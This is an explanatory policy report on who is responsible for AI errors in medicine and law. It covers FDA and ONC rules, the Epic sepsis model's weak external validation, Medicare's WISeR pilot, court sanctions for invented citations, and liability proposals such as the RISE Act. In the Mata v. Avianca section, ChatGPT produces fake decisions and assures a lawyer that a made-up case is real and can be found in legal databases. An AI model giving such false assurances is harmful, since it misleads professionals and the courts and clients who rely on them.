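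The paper ranks risk on two scales, the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output and how independently the software acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. The FDA also asks whether tools for generalists might be riskier than tools for specialists, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The question is worth asking about the January exemption too, since a general practitioner and a kidney specialist will not be equally good at reviewing advice on kidney failure.

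The FDA is considering a scheme for testing devices before sale that is modelled on how doctors qualify. A vendor would first run its device through standard tests of medical knowledge, safety and communication. The vendor would then confirm the results on real or realistic cases, perhaps by using old patient records or by running the device in a working clinic without letting it affect care. Running it silently in a clinic would show how often the device errs with that clinic's patients, but not how many of those errors the doctors would catch, because they would not be acting on its output.

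The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This is worth considering because nobody can test every question a user might ask, and the device may change whenever another company updates the AI model it runs on. The monitoring could include repeating the standard tests and having clinicians review samples of the output. Both would be much better than waiting for complaints, which most physicians in the San Francisco scribe study never made.

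This trade-off depends on good monitoring, though. Lenz says that the FDA has allowed for such a trade-off with other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice, and that the monitoring might require new legal powers. Responsibility for the monitoring is also unsettled, and the FDA is asking how to divide it among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others.

Hospitals and doctors mostly want vendors to catch AI errors. In an earlier consultation, the American Hospital Association, or AHA (2025), asked the FDA for monitoring standards that apply to vendors and increase with risk. In the latest round, provider groups argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Bettelheim reports that hospitals make this case because many systems are "black boxes" whose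 flaws are hard to identify from outside. The argument is persuasive for faults that appear at every site, but less so for an algorithm that fails only with one hospital's patients.

AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, has urged the FDA to keep its current approach and to avoid monitoring duties that ignore a product's actual risk, Bettelheim reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two scales to guide how much evidence a vendor needs, but not as a new way of classifying devices. The Chamber warns that sharp boundaries would lead manufacturers to design around the categories instead of the risks. This warning is somewhat credible because Gottlieb made much the same complaint about the 2022 guidance. The Chamber also asks the FDA for worked examples, since it is often unclear whether an output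 merely informs a user or directs one.

Gottlieb has proposed that Congress write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he wants these systems regulated, but not as commercial devices.

Any framework the FDA adopts for devices will not cover software that is exempt from being classified as one. The antibiotic software is legally a device, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce its device rules against it. Arnold & Porter note that the discussion paper leaves the January policy unchanged.

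### AI sold to other professions

Law, accounting and engineering have no equivalent of the FDA, so vendors can sell legal research tools, audit assistants and structural design programs without prior review by a federal agency. Regulators in these fields concentrate on the professionals. Courts and bar authorities discipline lawyers, audit regulators inspect audit firms, and state boards license engineers.

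Advertising law comes closest to imposing a general duty on vendors before sale. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the product's output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. This rule does little to make vendors measure their error rates, because a vendor that makes no claims about accuracy has much less to fear from it.

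Colorado tried to go further with its AI Act, passed in 2024, which required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to give buyers information about a system's data, testing and limits. High-risk systems were those that played a substantial part in decisions such as who gets a job, a loan, health care or legal services. Programs that draft contracts or check accounts would mostly fall outside that definition. The Act also targeted discrimination rather than error in general, so the developer of a tool that invented court cases equally often for every client would not have breached the Act's main duty.

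In 2025 the legislature postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026, partly to allow time for revisions. The 2024 text is therefore not a reliable guide to what the Act requires of vendors in December 2026.

The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's AI law by name and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for federal legislation to override state laws that conflict with national policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so vendors must still obey a state's AI law unless Congress overrides it, a court blocks it or the state changes it.

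## What vendors must disclose, and what buyers must test themselves

Many predictive tools reach doctors through the software that holds patients' records. They might warn that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or estimate who is likely to be readmitted. Since January 2025 a federal rule has required the makers of certified records software to tell hospitals how they built and tested such tools, including many that the FDA does not review. That requirement ends on 28 December 2026, after which hospitals that want the information will have to get it through their contracts with vendors or by running their own tests.

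### What the 2023 rule required

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs the programme that certifies health records software. Vendors don't have to take part, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A vendor that wants to sell to hospitals therefore has little choice but to take part.

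ONC finalised its HTI-1 rule in December 2023, with duties on decision support starting on 1 January 2025, according to an ONC timeline (2023). These duties applied to any tool that learns patterns from training data and produces a prediction, recommendation or similar output. The definition covered such tools regardless of their risk (DLA Piper, *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program*, 2023) and whether or not the FDA regarded them as medical devices.

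Vendors had to provide 31 pieces of information, which the rule called "source attributes", for each predictive tool they supplied. People in the field often call this set of information a model card and compare it to a nutrition label. The table groups the main attributes, with a sepsis alert as the example.

| Kind of information | What a hospital could learn about a sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Origin | Who developed it and who paid for it |
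| Purpose | Which patients and staff it is for, and what its output means |
| Limits | Known risks, and uses the vendor advises against |
| Development | What data the vendor trained it on, and whether it uses race, age or sex |
| Fairness | What the vendor did to find and reduce bias |
| Performance | How well it worked in tests, including tests on outside data |
| Upkeep | How the vendor monitors it and how often it updates it |

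Vendors had to write this in plain language and let users reach it on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). They also had to run a risk-management process for each tool. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* describes this process as a structured search for possible harms over the tool's whole life, in areas including reliability, fairness, safety and privacy.

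HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy, so a vendor could disclose a poor result and keep its certification. It also did not cover companies that sell AI directly to hospitals but don't make certified records software, so a hospital that bought an AI scribe from such a start-up could not expect a model card under the rule. ONC had considered requiring records software to show clearly when another company's tool came without this information, but Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* quotes the agency as saying it had not finalised that requirement.

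### What the 2026 rule removes

ONC released the new rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. The agency had proposed removing 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final version removes 14 and revises seven. ONC kept its proposed changes on AI, so vendors will no longer have to provide the source attributes, manage the risks of their predictive tools or keep their risk practices under review. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress from its audit office, GAO.

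HHS expects the whole rule to save $108.1 million a year, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The $1.55 billion in the title is the present value of those savings if they continue forever, discounted at 7% a year. The figure covers every change in the rule, including many that concern old technology rather than AI. It also measures savings for developers, so it doesn't show whether hospitals will spend more than that to replace what they have lost.

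ONC proposed removing the disclosure requirement, arguing that clinicians lacked the time or training to use the disclosures, that the expected benefits had not appeared, that other technology companies in health care faced no such requirement, and that removing it would help innovation. In the final rule, ONC added that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The essay also reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal.

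The EHR Association (2026), which represents records vendors, welcomed several of the changes in HTI-5, though its statement did not mention the AI disclosures. Vendors had complained for years about how much work HTI-1 required.

### Who the disclosures were for

ONC is probably right that few clinicians opened the model cards. A doctor who gets a sepsis alert needs to look at the patient, not at a description of the training data. Nonalgorithmic accepts this but argues, as some of the public comments did, that the real readers were the hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams. If one committee reads the card before buying and rejects a bad tool, every patient in the hospital benefits, and counting doctors' clicks would miss that benefit.

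This is a good argument, but it has two weaknesses. First, the government did have clinicians in mind. When HHS announced HTI-1 in 2023, it said the rule would let "clinical users" assess the algorithms they relied on, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. Second, ONC's complaint in the proposal went beyond clinicians. The agency said there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at a source attribute.

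The California Department of Justice (2026) tried to answer that complaint in a comment letter. Its inquiry into hospital algorithms, which began in 2022, found that many hospitals relied on the vendor's word that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and generally had little insight into how vendors built their models. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents called transparency important. These findings show that hospitals want this kind of information, but not that any hospital used an HTI-1 model card to reject a tool or change how it used one. The inquiry began more than two years before the cards were required, and survey respondents can call transparency important whether or not they would act on the information.

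Neither side has good evidence about how much hospitals used the cards. There was little time for it to appear, because ONC proposed scrapping the cards less than a year after the requirement began, and a hospital may go several years between major software purchases. Given so little evidence, ONC could have dropped the requirement to show the information to clinicians and kept the requirement to give it to buyers. Michael Craige, a company founder writing in The Regulatory Review, suggested publishing the information in a standard machine-readable form so that hospital committees could check it continuously.

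ONC's point about unequal treatment is stronger. Under HTI-1, a records vendor had to explain its sepsis alert, while a start-up selling a competing alert did not. The California Department of Justice replies that ONC should not lower its standard to match the least regulated companies, especially since a standard for nearly every hospital's records system influences the rest of the market. That is a reason to keep the requirement, but it is still unfair to records vendors.

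ONC's weakest argument is its appeal to other regulators. Many of these tools are exempt from FDA review. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination, requires hospitals and other health care providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age and similar variables. HTI-1 made vendors supply that information. From 28 December, hospitals still have this duty but no longer have a right to the information. Section 1557 also does not address tools that are equally inaccurate for everyone.

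### Getting the information by contract

A hospital can write the 31 attributes into its purchase agreement and require the vendor to supply them again with every update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. For tools already on the market, this should take vendors little extra work, because they have had to prepare the documents since 2025. Hospitals would be wise to save copies now. The Coalition for Health AI has tested a voluntary model card in 36 health systems, so buyers also have a template that does not depend on ONC.

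It will be harder to get the same information about new tools. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* suggests that contracts and market demand may preserve some of the removed functions. Large hospital systems can probably insist on this, but small hospitals have less bargaining power. Epic and Oracle together hold more than half of the market for records software, according to Doug McCormack, a health care investor, in PYMNTS's *Healthcare AI Rules Shift Risk From Regulators to Hospitals*. Once a hospital has trained its staff on one of these systems and built its procedures around it, switching to a competitor because of a missing model card would make little sense.

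The contract should also cover what a model card leaves out. The hospital needs permission to test the tool on its own patients, notice before the model changes, and a log showing which version was running on a given day. Without the log, nobody may be able to work out later why the software gave a particular recommendation. An indemnity clause commits the vendor to covering the hospital's losses, but it gives the hospital no information about how often the tool is wrong. A Senate bill called the RISE Act would instead offer AI developers protection from liability in exchange for disclosure.

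Vendors can also disclose wrong figures. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with a developer of generative AI for health care after an investigation into false claims about its products, a case the California Department of Justice cites. Even a figure that a vendor reports honestly may not hold at another hospital.

### The sepsis alert that did worse at Michigan

The best-known example is a sepsis model from Epic, which hundreds of American hospitals were using. In its own documents, Epic reported that the model scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a common accuracy measure called the area under the curve. This measure is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

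*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The study compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 (7%) of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

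The researchers then looked at an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended. The model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) and caught the other 843, so only about 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Many of those 843 patients were already getting treatment, and clinicians had failed to give antibiotics in time in only 183 of the cases.

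A hospital can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, or missed cases by lowering it, but changing the threshold can't reduce both. The area under the curve takes every threshold into account, and Michigan's figure was well below the vendor's.

Michigan's researchers could compare their own figure with one from the vendor, which is one of the things a model card provides. But a hospital that relied on the vendor's figure alone would have been misled. A model card can help a hospital reject a tool or decide what to test, but it can't replace the hospital's own testing.

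The 2021 results do not describe the current product, because Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The company changed how the model defined the start of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own data before using it. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but it also means the model may behave differently from one hospital to the next. A hospital in Ohio could then infer even less than before from a good result at Michigan.

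### What a local test involves

To test a sepsis alert silently, on current patients or old records, someone at the hospital has to decide which patients really had sepsis, count how many of them the tool flagged and how many alerts were false, and repeat the counts for different patient groups.

Small hospitals have too few cases to test a tool precisely, as well as too few staff. Suppose that 7% of stays involve sepsis, as at Michigan, and that the tool catches a third of the cases. A hospital with 10,000 stays a year would see about 700 cases, enough to measure the catch rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. One with 1,000 stays would see about 70, and its margin of error would be about 11 points. It could still notice that a tool misses most cases. But a test for bias against a group that makes up a tenth of its patients would rest on about seven cases a year, too few to be much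 use. Small hospitals would have to pool their results, so they need vendors to tell them which sites run the same version.

The test also has to measure the right outcome. The California Department of Justice describes a tool, examined by Obermeyer and colleagues in *Science* in 2019, that many hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. It used a patient's expected costs as a stand-in for medical need. The tool passed over many Black patients because they tended to have less access to care and so cost less than equally ill white patients. A hospital that compared predicted costs with actual costs could have concluded that the tool worked well. Removing race from the data would not have helped. Some hospitals in California's inquiry had removed race from their own tools' data without checking whether this affected bias.

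### How many hospitals test

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and most of those got them from their records vendor. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% said they had tested them for accuracy with their own data, and 44% said they had tested them for bias. Testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had higher operating margins or belonged to larger health systems.

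ONC's analysis of the 2024 survey gave higher figures. Roughly four in five hospitals that used predictive AI tested it for accuracy, and three in four tested it for bias. Both years' figures predate HTI-1's disclosure duties, so they can't show whether the model cards led to more testing. They also rely on hospitals' own answers, and a hospital might say it had tested the tool whether it looked at a few dozen alerts or repeated the whole Michigan study.

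The hospitals least able to test AI tools would benefit most from good information from vendors. Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, reports that health care organisations asked the department to help them evaluate AI tools. Four months later ONC finalised HTI-5, which reduced vendors' paperwork. That change might be easier to defend if the government had offered a public testing service in exchange, since one good test of a widely used tool can save hundreds of hospitals from repeating much of the work.

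### Watching for decline

A tool that passes its test can get worse if the hospital starts to treat different patients or record laboratory results differently, or if the vendor changes the model. HTI-1 made vendors describe how they would monitor their tools, and its risk-management process continued after the sale. Some vendors will keep monitoring to protect their reputations, but the hospital can no longer count on it. Nonalgorithmic says that "if no one inside the institution watches, no one does", which slightly overstates the problem.

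Sepsis alerts are hard to monitor because a successful alert can look like a false alarm. If a doctor responds by treating the infection early, the patient may never develop sepsis. A hospital that only compares alerts with final diagnoses could conclude that a useful tool has stopped working. It therefore also needs to record what doctors did after each alert, including which alerts they dismissed and why. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to record overridden alerts, reversed outputs and the time each review took.

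Douglas Grimm, a health care lawyer, told PYMNTS that deregulation shifts the costs of oversight rather than removing them. It makes sense for a hospital to bear the cost of monitoring its own results, but the vendor can describe its training data or test a new version before release more cheaply than its customers can.

### Medicare checks its own vendors

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, is one large buyer that did check. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Companies use AI and human reviewers to decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments before patients receive them, according to Benesch's *CMS Announces “WISeR” Model* (2025). The treatments include skin substitutes for wounds. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge,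 says a licensed clinician makes every decision not to pay.

The vendors have a financial reason to deny treatments. They can earn up to 20% of the resulting savings, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot. Those records show that poor quality scores reduce a vendor's payments by only 5% to 10%. At the top rate, a vendor that saved Medicare $10,000 by denying a treatment would earn $2,000, and would still earn at least $1,800 with a poor score. CMS was therefore relying mostly on its own checks to keep the vendors careful.

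Those checks found problems. An early set of records showed that two vendors had denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved, and EFF reports that CMS made it submit a plan to correct its failings. EFF released more records on 27 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of those records, CMS sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months. The demands concerned late decisions, denials that appeared to be inaccurate, and a website for doctors that was not ready on time. Some of these problems were administrative, so the demands do not show that four of the six AI systems were inaccurate.

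The Texas figures are more informative about the AI. It approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the share to 84%. For every 1,000 requests, the AI approved 620 and left 380 for human reviewers, who approved 220 of them (58%) and denied 160.

These figures don't establish that the AI had a 22% error rate. Since a clinician has to make every denial, the AI may have referred requests to reviewers simply because its confidence was low, as it was designed to do. Nor did anyone establish which of the 380 referred requests deserved approval. The reviewers approved 220, so they wrongly denied at least 80 if 300 deserved approval, and wrongly approved at least 20 if only 200 did. The figures also don't show how many of the AI's 620 approvals were mistakes, and they come from one state.

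Human review changed the outcome for more than a fifth of requests, in a programme where the vendors had a reason to let denials stand. If the vendors had treated everything the AI did not approve as a denial, 38% of requests would have failed instead of 16%. A hospital that kept the same two numbers for its own tools would at least know whether its reviewers were changing outcomes. To find out whether the reviewers were right, it would need a second clinician, who had not seen the AI's answer, to examine a random sample of cases, including ones the AI had approved.

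CMS had advantages that most hospitals lack. It wrote the terms of the pilot, and Parsons Behle's *In 2026, Medicare Gets WISeR About Dealing with Waste, Fraud and Abuse* describes plans for routine audits of the vendors' decisions. But CMS did not announce the compliance demands, so an insurer considering one of the same vendors would not have heard about them from the agency.

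## The professional's duty to verify AI output

An error that both the vendor and the buyer miss reaches the person who signs the work. That person's duty to check mostly comes from rules older than AI. A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for it, and a doctor who signs a note is responsible for it, no matter what produced the draft. Courts and licensing bodies have mostly applied these rules to AI unchanged. The rules are based on the assumption that a careful professional can find the errors, which holds better for some errors than for others.

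### What lawyers have to check

In July 2024 the American Bar Association explained in Formal Opinion 512 how its model rules of conduct apply to generative AI. Lawyers have to understand what a tool can and cannot do, but they don't have to be AI experts. Partners have to set policies on AI and make sure their staff follow them. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge for time spent checking AI output, but not for the hours the AI saved.

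The ABA leaves the amount of checking to the lawyer's judgment, since the right amount depends on the tool and the task. Its example is a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer may not need to read every contract.

Checking a small sample is sensible, but it proves less than it might seem to. Suppose a lawyer checks 50 summaries and finds no mistakes. The tool's true error rate could still be almost 6%, because a tool with that error rate would produce 50 correct summaries in a row about one time in 20. If the full set has 2,000 contracts, more than 100 summaries could be wrong. That may be good enough for deciding which contracts to read first, but not for telling a client that none of the contracts has a penalty for early termination.

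Opinion 512 is advisory. State courts adopt the rules that bind lawyers, and state authorities do the disciplining.

In federal court, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign every written motion, or the party personally if they have no lawyer. By presenting the document to the court, the lawyer certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, or in a reasonable argument for changing the law, and that its factual claims have or will probably have evidence behind them. The lawyer certifies this "to the best of the person's knowledge", but only after an inquiry that was reasonable in the circumstances, so a lawyer who never looked up a case can't rely on a sincere belief that it exists.

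If an opponent asks for sanctions under Rule 11, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the document and avoid them. A judge can also raise the problem without being asked, and then the 21 days do not apply. The penalty should be no larger than needed to deter the lawyer and others from doing the same thing, and the lawyer's firm normally shares it.

Rule 11 suits invented citations well because they are quick to check. A lawyer can find out in a minute or so whether a case exists by searching a legal database. Reading the case to confirm that it supports the argument takes longer, but lawyers had to do that before AI too. A doctor who wants to check whether a patient mentioned an allergy at a past visit has no comparable source unless the clinic kept a recording.

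### Mata v. Avianca

In the best-known case of invented citations, Roberto Mata sued Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a 2019 flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the lawsuit because he had missed the two-year deadline in the treaty that governs international flights. Mata's lawyers needed to show that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

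Steven Schwartz, who had handled the case from the start, used ChatGPT to look for precedents. He was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing it, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief they filed in March 2023. LoDuca did not read any of the cases it cited. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him.

Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find several of the cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to supply copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT, which produced text for the missing decisions, and LoDuca filed it. Six of the decisions were fake. Schwartz had also asked whether one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was and that he could find it in the standard legal databases.

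In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered the lawyers to write to their client and to each real judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. His main complaint was that the lawyers had stood by the cases after both their opponent and the court had questioned them, and he indicated that he might have treated them differently if they had admitted the problem in March. Castel dismissed Mata's lawsuit the same day because it was filed too late.

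Rule 11 put the duty on LoDuca, who knew least about where the citations came from, but he could easily have caught the error by looking up one case. The other side's lawyers, who were paid to find fault with the brief, caught it instead. A medical note has no equivalent reader, because the next doctor to open it will usually be hoping it is right.

### Sanctions since 2023

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material in filings. It listed about 120 cases in May 2025 and more than 500 by November, and the total will be well above that a year later. Charlotin said in 2025 that he had gone from finding about two cases a week to two or three a day.

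The database does not measure how often lawyers file invented citations, because it includes many people who represented themselves and leaves out every fake that nobody noticed or that a judge let pass without comment. Part of the increase probably comes from opponents and judges who have learned to look for fakes. Still, lawyers kept filing invented citations after the problem made front-page news in 2023, even though a minute of checking would have prevented the mistake.

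Judges have responded with larger penalties. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawyer at one firm used AI tools, including some made for legal research, to write an outline. The lawyer sent it to a second firm, which used it in a brief without knowing that AI had been involved. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, a retired judge handling the dispute for the court, wrote that the brief had nearly persuaded him before he looked up the cases. In May 2025 he ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 towards the other side's costs. Either firm could have caught the errors, but the handover made it easy for each to assume that the other had checked.

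Two months later, Judge Anna Manasco went further in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a lawsuit about conditions in Alabama's prisons. One of the state's outside lawyers had added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them. Manasco publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case, referred them to the state bar and ordered them to show her decision to their clients and to the judges in their other cases. She did not fine them, writing that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite".

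Manasco was right that a fine of a few thousand dollars means little to a large firm, and losing a case in front of one's other clients is a much stronger deterrent. But a harsher penalty works only on lawyers who think they might be doing something wrong. Schwartz believed that ChatGPT was a kind of search engine and could not make up a case. Training, or software that automatically looks up every citation, would probably do more to prevent a mistake like his than the fear of disqualification.

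Judges have also failed to catch AI errors, and Rule 11 does not apply to them. In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that their staff had used AI to draft rulings the judges later withdrew because of errors. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review was complete. Both also said they had since tightened their procedures, but a party to a case cannot have a judge fined for such an error.

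### What doctors have to check

The Federation of State Medical Boards, the national association of the boards that license and can discipline doctors, adopted a position on AI in April 2024. It holds that doctors who use AI are ultimately responsible for its use and should answer for any harm that results. The federation expects them to apply their own judgment to the output and to be able to explain why they followed it or didn't.

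The American Medical Association (AMA) objected to the federation's principles. Its Jesse Ehrenfeld told Law360 that the principles created a new duty for physicians and made them solely liable for harm, whereas the AMA favoured "shared liability". Glenn Cohen, a professor of health law at Harvard, was surprised by how much responsibility the federation put on physicians. He suggested that hospitals should carry some of the liability if they buy or introduce AI badly, and that developers could share it too.

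Ehrenfeld's "solely" goes a little too far, because a doctor can be ultimately responsible to a licensing board while a court makes a hospital or a vendor pay. The federation's position is also only a recommendation to state boards, which can suspend a licence but do not award damages to patients. Boards have no authority over software companies, so it makes sense that their guidance is about doctors. But a board that followed the federation's position literally could discipline a doctor for an error that no doctor could have noticed.

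Texas Senate Bill 1188, which took effect on 1 September 2025, lets health care practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's record. Practitioners must review every record the AI creates, following the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and must tell patients about the AI. The attorney general can seek penalties starting at $5,000 for a negligent violation, and licensing agencies can discipline repeat offenders.

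The Texas law specifies who must review a record but gives little detail on how carefully they must do it. The state would find that care as hard to judge afterwards as a court would. The law covers AI that a practitioner uses "for diagnostic purposes", so it may not apply to an AI scribe that only writes down what the doctor and patient said. The medical board's ordinary rules still require Texas doctors to keep accurate records, whichever tool they use.

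Doctors also share the hospitals' duty under Section 1557, the federal ban on discrimination in health care, to make "reasonable efforts" to find out which tools use race, sex, age and similar variables, and to reduce the risk that those tools lead to discrimination. The duty took effect on 1 May 2025 and covers providers that receive federal money, including any doctor who runs a practice that takes Medicare or Medicaid patients.

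What counts as reasonable depends on the provider. When HHS issued the rule, it said it would consider a provider's size and resources, whether the provider used the tool as the developer intended, what information the developer had supplied, and whether the provider had a process for evaluating tools. A large hospital would therefore have to do more than a doctor who practises alone, but no provider has to reverse-engineer the software.

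The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (November 2024) supported a ban on discrimination by algorithms but "strongly opposed" making physicians newly liable for using AI. A separate AMA article, *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, acknowledged that the final rule was much more permissive than the department's first proposal. The association still worried that doctors could face penalties for relying on a tool that turned out to discriminate.

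That worry is more reasonable now than it was in 2024, because HTI-5 ends the disclosures that would have helped doctors meet the duty, while the duty remains. A federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025 but left in place the duty to look for race, age and the other variables.

### The RISE Act: protect vendors that disclose

One could argue that if doctors and lawyers have to check a tool's output, the vendor should tell them what to look for. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, takes this approach. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on 12 June 2025. Its findings state that unclear liability "impedes the responsible integration of these beneficial technologies" and that many AI systems reveal too little for professionals to judge when to use them. The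 bill would give professionals the information they need to meet their duty to understand their tools.

A vendor would be immune from civil lawsuits over an error if a licensed professional was using the product to serve a client. "Error" covers false, misleading or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could have foreseen would cause harm, and also any failure to do what the product claims to do. To qualify, the vendor would have to publish three things and keep them up to date:

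- a model card, which describes the training data, the test methods and results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards against errors
- the model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that the product receives before a user types anything, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate its answers
- clear documentation for professionals of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the tasks it suits

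The vendor could black out trade secrets in the specification if they had nothing to do with safety, but would have to give a written reason each time. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. Patients could still sue under state law for fraud or knowing misrepresentation, or if the product was not used by a professional for professional work.

The duty to update is weaker than it first appears. A vendor has 30 days to revise its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new way the product fails. Suppose a vendor learns on 1 March that its scribe omits allergies when a patient answers in Spanish, and tells nobody. If the omission harms a patient on 20 March, the vendor is still within its 30 days. If it harms a patient on 10 April, the vendor loses its immunity only if the missing update caused the harm. The vendor could argue that the doctor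 never read its documents and so would not have seen the warning. It could also meet its duty by publishing a warning and leaving the fault in place, although a court might eventually call that reckless.

The best argument for the RISE Act is that it would make vendors publish much more than they do now. HTI-1 never required them to reveal a product's hidden instructions, and it covered only health records software, while the bill would also cover tools for lawyers, accountants and engineers. In Shavell's example of informed buyers, a careful manufacturer won customers even though no court would have made it pay for their losses. If model cards let hospitals compare error rates, competition could give vendors some of the incentive to be careful that lawsuits give them now.

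The bill does not require figures that buyers can compare. A model card has to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so if every vendor's card is vague, a vague card is enough. The bill sets no minimum accuracy and requires no outside check of the numbers. Vendors also have to document only the limitations they know about, so one that tests its product thoroughly will have a longer and less attractive list than one that doesn't, and each serious fault it discovers starts a 30-day deadline. Patients can't reject a badly documented scribe, because they don't choose the software.

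The bill also does not reduce what a professional might owe. A patient who could no longer sue the vendor could still sue the doctor and the hospital, who might be unable to recover any of the money from the vendor. It is unclear whether even the vendor's contractual promise to cover the hospital's losses would survive, because the immunity would override "any claim arising under State law" over an error it covers. Congress could fix this with one sentence exempting contractual promises.

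The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Lummis introduced it. The bill was meant to take effect on 1 December 2025, but that date passed without a vote in either chamber. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

### The AMA: protect doctors who use tools properly

The AMA would move liability in the opposite direction. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework, published on 29 October 2026, divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Such clauses can make a hospital or doctor cover losses caused by the vendor's own product. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the AMA's reasoning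 that physicians should not be expected to serve as the safeguard against AI harm to patients, because much of how AI is built and introduced is outside their control.

Two weeks later the association turned this into a request for legislation. Bettelheim reports that it wants federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It also wants vendors to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. Under its proposal, a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires the use of a particular product would be responsible for harm caused by an error in it.

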